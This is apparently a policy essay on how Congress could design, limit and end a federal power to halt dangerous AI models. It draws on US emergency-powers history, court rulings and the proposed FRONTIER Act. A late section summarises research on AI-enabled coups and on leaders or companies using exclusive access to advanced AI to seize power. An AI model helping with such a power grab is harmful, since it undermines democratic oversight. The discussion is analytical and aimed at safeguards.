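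Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for federal authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Its support suggests that some companies would accept a shutdown power, though they would presumably care a lot about how soon they could reach a judge.

Trahan had published only an outline of her revision by late November, so there is still time to change the procedure. The simplest amendment would let the district court hear a challenge to a provisional order from the first day while leaving the order in force unless the judge paused it. The bill already does this for final orders.

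## How the power ends, and who holds it

The argument's fourth premise is that the public and its representatives can still contest, revise or end what the official does. A developer can contest an order in court, but judges ask only whether the order is lawful. If most people come to think a lawful order is a mistake, their representatives have to be able to end it. Congress tried to secure that ability in 1976 with a general law on emergency powers, but lost most of it seven years later.

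### The veto Congress lost

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as Becky Little recounted for History.com. They included one that Roosevelt declared when he closed the banks in 1933 and one that Truman declared during the Korean War. Presidents could still use powers that Congress had meant for those crises.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, ended these old powers two years after it became law. For new emergencies, a president must publicly declare the emergency and name the statutes he is using. The emergency lapses after a year unless he publishes a notice renewing it. The Act also originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

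The Supreme Court removed that last check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain in the United States. The House of Representatives then voted to deport him under a law that let either house of Congress overrule such decisions. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving its power away.

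In 1976 members of Congress accepted presidential emergency powers on the understanding that a majority could stop a president from using them. *Chadha* removed that condition but left the powers in place. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act so that ending an emergency requires a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

In 2019, President Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a border wall and got $1.375 billion. On 15 February he declared a national emergency, which let him move another $3.6 billion from military construction projects. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) describes the declaration as an explicit attempt to get around Congress over a policy dispute.

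The House voted 245–182 to end the emergency, and the Senate, which Trump's party controlled, agreed by 59–41. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Both houses passed a second resolution that September, and Trump vetoed that too. The Senate voted 53–36 to override him, which was also short of two-thirds. The emergency ended when President Biden took office in January 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back in 2025.

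Even getting a vote can be hard. The Act gives each house a deadline, in calendar days, for voting on a resolution to end an emergency. In March 2025 House Republicans adopted a rule that no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for resolutions against Trump's emergencies on Canada, Mexico and China, so the deadline never arrived.

### Emergencies that last for decades

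The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), from a law institute at New York University, lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. About 47 were clearly still in force, the oldest dating from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Other counts differ slightly, partly because nobody formally ended or renewed a few emergencies, such as the 2009 swine flu emergency. Reason's *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (2025) put the figure at roughly 50 in mid-2025, and The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* put it at 48. In May 2026 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reported that 25 emergencies had lasted ten years or longer.

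Congress has ended only one of the 91 emergencies, the one for COVID-19, in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution ending it, but he had already announced that he would end the emergency himself in May.

These numbers are less worrying than they look, because most of the old emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, terrorists or drug traffickers, and Congress may be content for presidents to renew them. The greater concern is how many powers a declaration makes available. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, counted nearly 100 statutory powers for which the declaration is the only real condition, and noted that courts often refuse to examine whether an emergency exists.

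Presidents also declare emergencies more readily than they used to. Trump declared nine in the first eight months of his second term, which Goitein called a record, and the Brennan Center listed eleven by June 2026. Biden declared eleven in four years, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. Trump based one of his, an energy emergency, on a shortage of supply, but Diamond pointed out that the administration used it to keep coal plants open while trying to block wind farms. Complaints come from both parties. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* criticized Biden for using the COVID-19 emergency to forgive student loans.

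### Evidence from other countries

The United States is unusual in leaving emergency powers almost entirely to statutes. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, and half of the governments with such provisions used them during the pandemic, according to the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt in *State of Emergency*. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter on the design of these provisions, uses 31 features to sort 351 past and present constitutions into six families.

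The details seem to affect what governments do. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency after a large natural disaster where the legislature had more power. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears legislative control would paralyze a government. They also found evidence that constitutional limits affect even governments that took power in a military coup.

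Governments still break the rules fairly often. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 (about 13%) unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber had to approve them.

That last result complicates the case for having Congress approve emergency orders. It may arise partly because a constitution with more requirements gives a government more of them to break. But some governments may skip a vote they expect to lose, and Trump's use of emergency powers after Congress refused him money for the border wall fits that explanation. If so, a law that requires an approval vote also needs something like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause, so that an official who avoids the vote has no other legal route.

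Broad powers do not clearly make governments better at handling emergencies. Between 1990 and 2011, across as many as 122 countries, natural disasters killed more people for a given number affected where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. This is a correlation, and governments that are bad at disaster relief may also favor broad powers.

Using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney found in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode during a state of emergency. Countries in serious trouble are more likely both to declare an emergency and to see their democracy erode, so the emergency powers are probably not responsible for all of the difference. An order against one AI model is also much narrower than a state of emergency, which often lets a government censor newspapers or detain people. This evidence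 therefore applies less directly to a shutdown law than the evidence on how governments evade limits.

### Making inaction end the power

Since 1985, a president who wants to continue an emergency has needed the support of only a third of one house, because that is enough to sustain his veto. Congress can change this without using the kind of legislative veto struck down in *Chadha*, by providing that an emergency ends on a set date unless both houses vote to continue it. They would send the extension to the president as an ordinary joint resolution, but he would have no reason to veto a measure he had asked for.

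In 2019, after Trump's border-wall emergency declaration, Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed the ARTICLE ONE Act, which would have ended any new emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and would have required approval again each year. Trump's emergency would almost certainly have ended under this rule, since majorities in both houses opposed it. A Senate committee approved the bill that summer, but the full Senate never voted on it. H.R. 3908, a 2025 House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, would end an emergency on the earliest of several dates and require Congress to enact any renewal. Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill of this kind. Congress has more leverage when it creates a new power, because a president who wants the power has to accept its conditions.

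Bruce Ackerman, a Yale law professor, went further in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 2001. He accepted that a president must be able to act alone for a week or two after a terrorist attack. The emergency would then need a majority vote to continue for two or three months, 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. A minority could therefore end any long emergency. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to have a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency, so that the government's supporters could not control what the public learned about it.

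He took the idea partly from South Africa, whose 1996 constitution lets parliament extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority and afterwards only with 60%. South Africa is also the source of one of the best objections to the idea. In the pandemic, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament, so the 60% rule never applied. The state of disaster lasted for more than two years.

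David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, objected in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that Ackerman relied too much on legislators and too little on judges. A majority may tolerate an emergency for years if the harm falls on an unpopular minority. An AI developer could be in that position, since polls in 2026 showed broad support for restricting the industry. But developers have money and lobbyists, so they are more likely to win support in Congress than most of the people governments detain in emergencies.

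The 80% stage is the hardest part to defend for AI. Twenty-one senators could end an order, and the 22 senators from the eleven smallest states represent about 3% of Americans. A developer would need to persuade only a few legislators to get a dangerous model running again. Under American law, a statute also cannot stop a later Congress from passing a new law by simple majority, so the higher thresholds would bind only as long as most members wanted to keep them.

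| Design | Who can keep the measure going | What Congress needs to end it early | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act, as passed in 1976 | The president, by yearly notice | A majority in each house | It continues |
| National Emergencies Act, since 1985 | The president, by yearly notice | A majority and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house | It continues |
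| FRONTIER Act final order | The Secretary, every 90 days | The same as since 1985 | It continues |
| Lee's 2019 bill | Congress, after 30 days | The same as since 1985 | It ends after 30 days |
| Ackerman's proposal | Congress, by rising majorities | Enough votes to deny the required majority | It ends within two weeks |

### Renewing an order against an AI model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the text before the U.S. House, would let the Secretary of Commerce renew a final order "for one or more successive periods" of up to 90 days. Congress would get a copy of each renewal and a general report twice a year, but it would not vote on renewals. To end an order that the president supported, Congress would need enough votes to override a veto, as it did when it tried to end the national emergency used to fund the border wall.

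In other respects the bill is much stricter than the National Emergencies Act, which lets a president renew an emergency almost without explanation. In 2024 Biden continued the emergency that President Bush declared after the September 2001 attacks, in a notice reprinted in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. His stated reason was that "the terrorist threat continues". For each renewal under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to publish a new written finding based on the facts at the time, and she could face a court challenge. She would also have to lift the order once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

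These requirements test whether the Secretary has reasons for a suspension, not whether the country still accepts its drawbacks. Suppose she suspends a model on 1 March 2027 and finds each quarter that it could still help someone attack a power grid. Even if every finding were honest and every renewal lawful, by March 2029 the order would have kept a major product off the market for two years based on one vote in 2026, and members of Congress might never have had to say whether they agreed with the suspension.

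A modest change would let the Secretary issue the provisional order and one final order on her own, which together could last 135 days. In the example, her authority would run out on 14 July 2027 unless both houses had voted to continue the suspension for a fixed period, perhaps a year. The statute would have to limit Senate debate, or 41 senators could end the order by delaying the vote. Congress would decide after the immediate emergency has passed, when there is time for hearings.

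One objection is that legislators would be judging a single company, and the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a named person without a trial. The developer would sue but would probably lose. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a law that barred federal agencies from using products from the Russian security company Kaspersky, because the law's purpose was to protect government systems. A vote to continue a safety order has a similar purpose, as long as Congress does not add penalties for past behavior.

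Few members could evaluate the evidence themselves, which is another objection to holding a vote, and the developer's lobbyists would offer them their own interpretation. But a vote would make members answer for the balance between the risk and the lost services, which is the decision Schoenbrod accused them of avoiding. They already vote on wars and weapons programs with evidence that is similarly hard to evaluate.

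### When the order ends but the danger does not

A model that could help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after a 135-day restriction on it expires. If Congress were busy or deadlocked when that happened, the model would go back into use even though no one had decided it was safe.

Legal authority over a danger can expire while the danger remains. In July 2023 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security's antiterrorism program for chemical plants expire. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but a single senator objected to passing the extension quickly, and the Senate left for its summer recess. The department's inspectors lost their authority over thousands of sites, which still held the same chemicals. Two years later Congress still had not restored the program.

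Executives can also forget a deadline. President Obama renewed an Iran emergency early, in January 2017, and the Trump administration missed the new anniversary, so the emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018, according to the Brennan Center. The lapse had little effect because nobody with an interest in it was tracking the date, but an AI developer losing millions of dollars a day under an order would know exactly when it expired.

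When a power expires, the government sometimes continues it under a different law. Congress let the main export-control statute lapse several times between 1983 and 2001, and each time the president declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force. The last of these emergencies sustained the regulations for 17 years, until Congress passed the 2018 Act that Lutnick used against Anthropic. That emergency was still in force in 2026, according to the Brennan Center's list. If the FRONTIER Act's order power lapsed while the exclusivity clause remained, officials could not openly use another law in its place, but they would also have no lawful means of stopping an imminent catastrophe.

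Congress can reduce the danger of an accidental lapse without giving the Secretary indefinite power. It could guarantee a vote by a fixed date, so that no senator could block one by objecting. If the vote failed, the full suspension could be replaced for another 90 days by milder conditions, such as reporting on misuse and keeping the safeguards the order required. Congress could also require the developer to give 60 days' notice before publishing the model's weights, since that is the one step no later order could reverse. The Secretary would have time to seek a new order if the facts changed.

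This leaves a disagreement about who should bear the risk of deadlock. People who think a model might kill thousands will want the suspension to continue until someone decides to lift it, while people who fear the government more will want it to end unless someone decides to keep it. The severity of the harm in the FRONTIER Act's definition supports the first view for the early weeks. That support weakens the longer an order lasts, because the government has had time to make its case to Congress or ask for a permanent law. A danger that is still there after a year is a lasting feature of the technology, and ordinary legislation suits it better than repeated emergency findings.

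### A commission the president can dismiss

Both July bills give the power to a cabinet secretary. One person can decide quickly and is clearly responsible for the decision. But the president can fire a secretary for signing an order or for refusing to sign one, so the secretary can act independently only as far as the president allows.

For ninety years Congress could instead give sensitive powers to commissions whose members served fixed terms and could be dismissed by the president only for misconduct or neglect. In March 2025 Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, as Texas Standard reported. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could do so, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners.

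The ruling very probably covers an AI safety commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the Court's view, an agency uses executive power when it enforces a congressional mandate against private parties, as it would by ordering a company to shut down a model. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court upheld removal protections for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no such tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent why agencies that influence monetary policy should be the only exception.

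Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, observed that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents could dismiss their members at will. Congress may now need a veto-proof majority to take the power back, as happened with emergency powers after *Chadha*. In both cases Congress granted a power with a condition, the Court struck down the condition, and the president kept the power.

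In a third case, a court strikes down the limits on the power but leaves the power in place. Congress could guard against this by adding a clause that ends the power if its limits are struck down. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such clause, so a court might strike down its exclusivity clause as a restriction on the president and leave the Secretary's new powers intact. If Congress did add a clause ending the power, however, a developer that won a constitutional challenge to one limit would be free of every order under the law.

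A commission would be useful even if the president could fire its members. Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority large enough to need a vote from the minority party, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. But a president could defeat these rules by dismissing members. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump removed one member, and could not decide cases for most of that year. Without a quorum, a commission could not approve new models under a licensing law, so they would stay off the market, and it could not stop any model under an emergency-order power.

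### One signature or several

Even if every official who could hold the power answers to the president, the number of signatures required still matters. Suppose two secretaries each have a 30% chance of refusing to act when they should, and their judgments are independent. If both must sign, action is blocked 51% of the time. If either may sign, it is blocked only 9% of the time. But requiring both signatures also makes misuse harder, because it takes two willing officials instead of one. In reality the judgments would not be independent, because the same president chose both officials and can pressure them both.

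This suggests different rules at different stages. Either the Secretary of Commerce or the Secretary of Homeland Security could start a short suspension, which limits the damage if one of them is absent or doesn't believe the danger is real. A longer order would need both signatures and then a vote in Congress. The Dodd-Frank votes are a stricter version of this idea, but they come before the government acts and suit a danger that develops over days.

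The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but that adviser depends on her because she also appoints the Under Secretary, apparently without a Senate vote. If Congress required Senate confirmation for the Under Secretary and the Under Secretary's signature on every final order, the Secretary would have to persuade an official whom senators had examined. The president could still dismiss the Under Secretary, but he would have to do it in public. When Richard Nixon ordered the firing of the Watergate prosecutor in October 1973, his attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office instead of carrying out the order. The third official in line complied, but the departures turned much of the country against Nixon.

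Congress should also decide who holds the power when an office is empty. Acting secretaries whom the Senate had not confirmed for the job ran the Department of Homeland Security from April 2019 until the end of Trump's first term. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an acting secretary could presumably shut down a model. Limiting the power to officials the Senate has confirmed for some post would let a deputy act but exclude a temporary appointee from outside the government.

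### Halting a rival's AI

A government could use a shutdown power to stay in office. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argued that leaders have usually needed many people's cooperation to seize power, and that advanced AI could replace those people. They also warned that a few leaders could get exclusive access to the most capable systems. An official who could switch off every rival's model and keep one for the government would be close to having that exclusive access.

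The FRONTIER Act contains two provisions that make this easier, though their purposes are reasonable. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so the Secretary could not suspend a model on the ground that the army was using it dangerously. She could also limit an order to particular people or uses. That lets her avoid a total shutdown when a narrower order would work, but it also lets her cut off a model's public users and leave federal agencies with access. Lutnick relaxed the June order against Anthropic for about 100 approved organizations before lifting it, which showed how easily an order can produce a list of favored users.

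A Secretary could make the abuse more effective by timing it around an election. A provisional order issued on 1 September of an election year could last until 16 October, and a final order could then last until mid-January. Opposition campaigns, newspapers and law firms that relied on the model would have to do without it during those months. The Secretary would need a model with real dangers to make the order plausible, but by 2028 most frontier models will probably have some.

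A president might also abuse a halt power by leaving an ally's dangerous model running. Without such a power, a government would be poorly equipped to stop a company's leaders from using their own model to gain power over the government. Refusing to create a halt power therefore makes a government less likely to use AI to entrench itself, but someone else still could.

Congress could add two rules without slowing down the first order. It could require that any suspension of a model apply to federal users as well, unless the Secretary tells the oversight committees which agencies are keeping access and why. It could also adopt Ackerman's idea of letting the minority party call witnesses and see the full evidence.

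Members of both parties have some reason to accept such limits, because someone they fear could hold the power. If the bill became law in December 2026, Trump's Secretary would hold it for about two years, and nobody knows who would hold it after January 2029.
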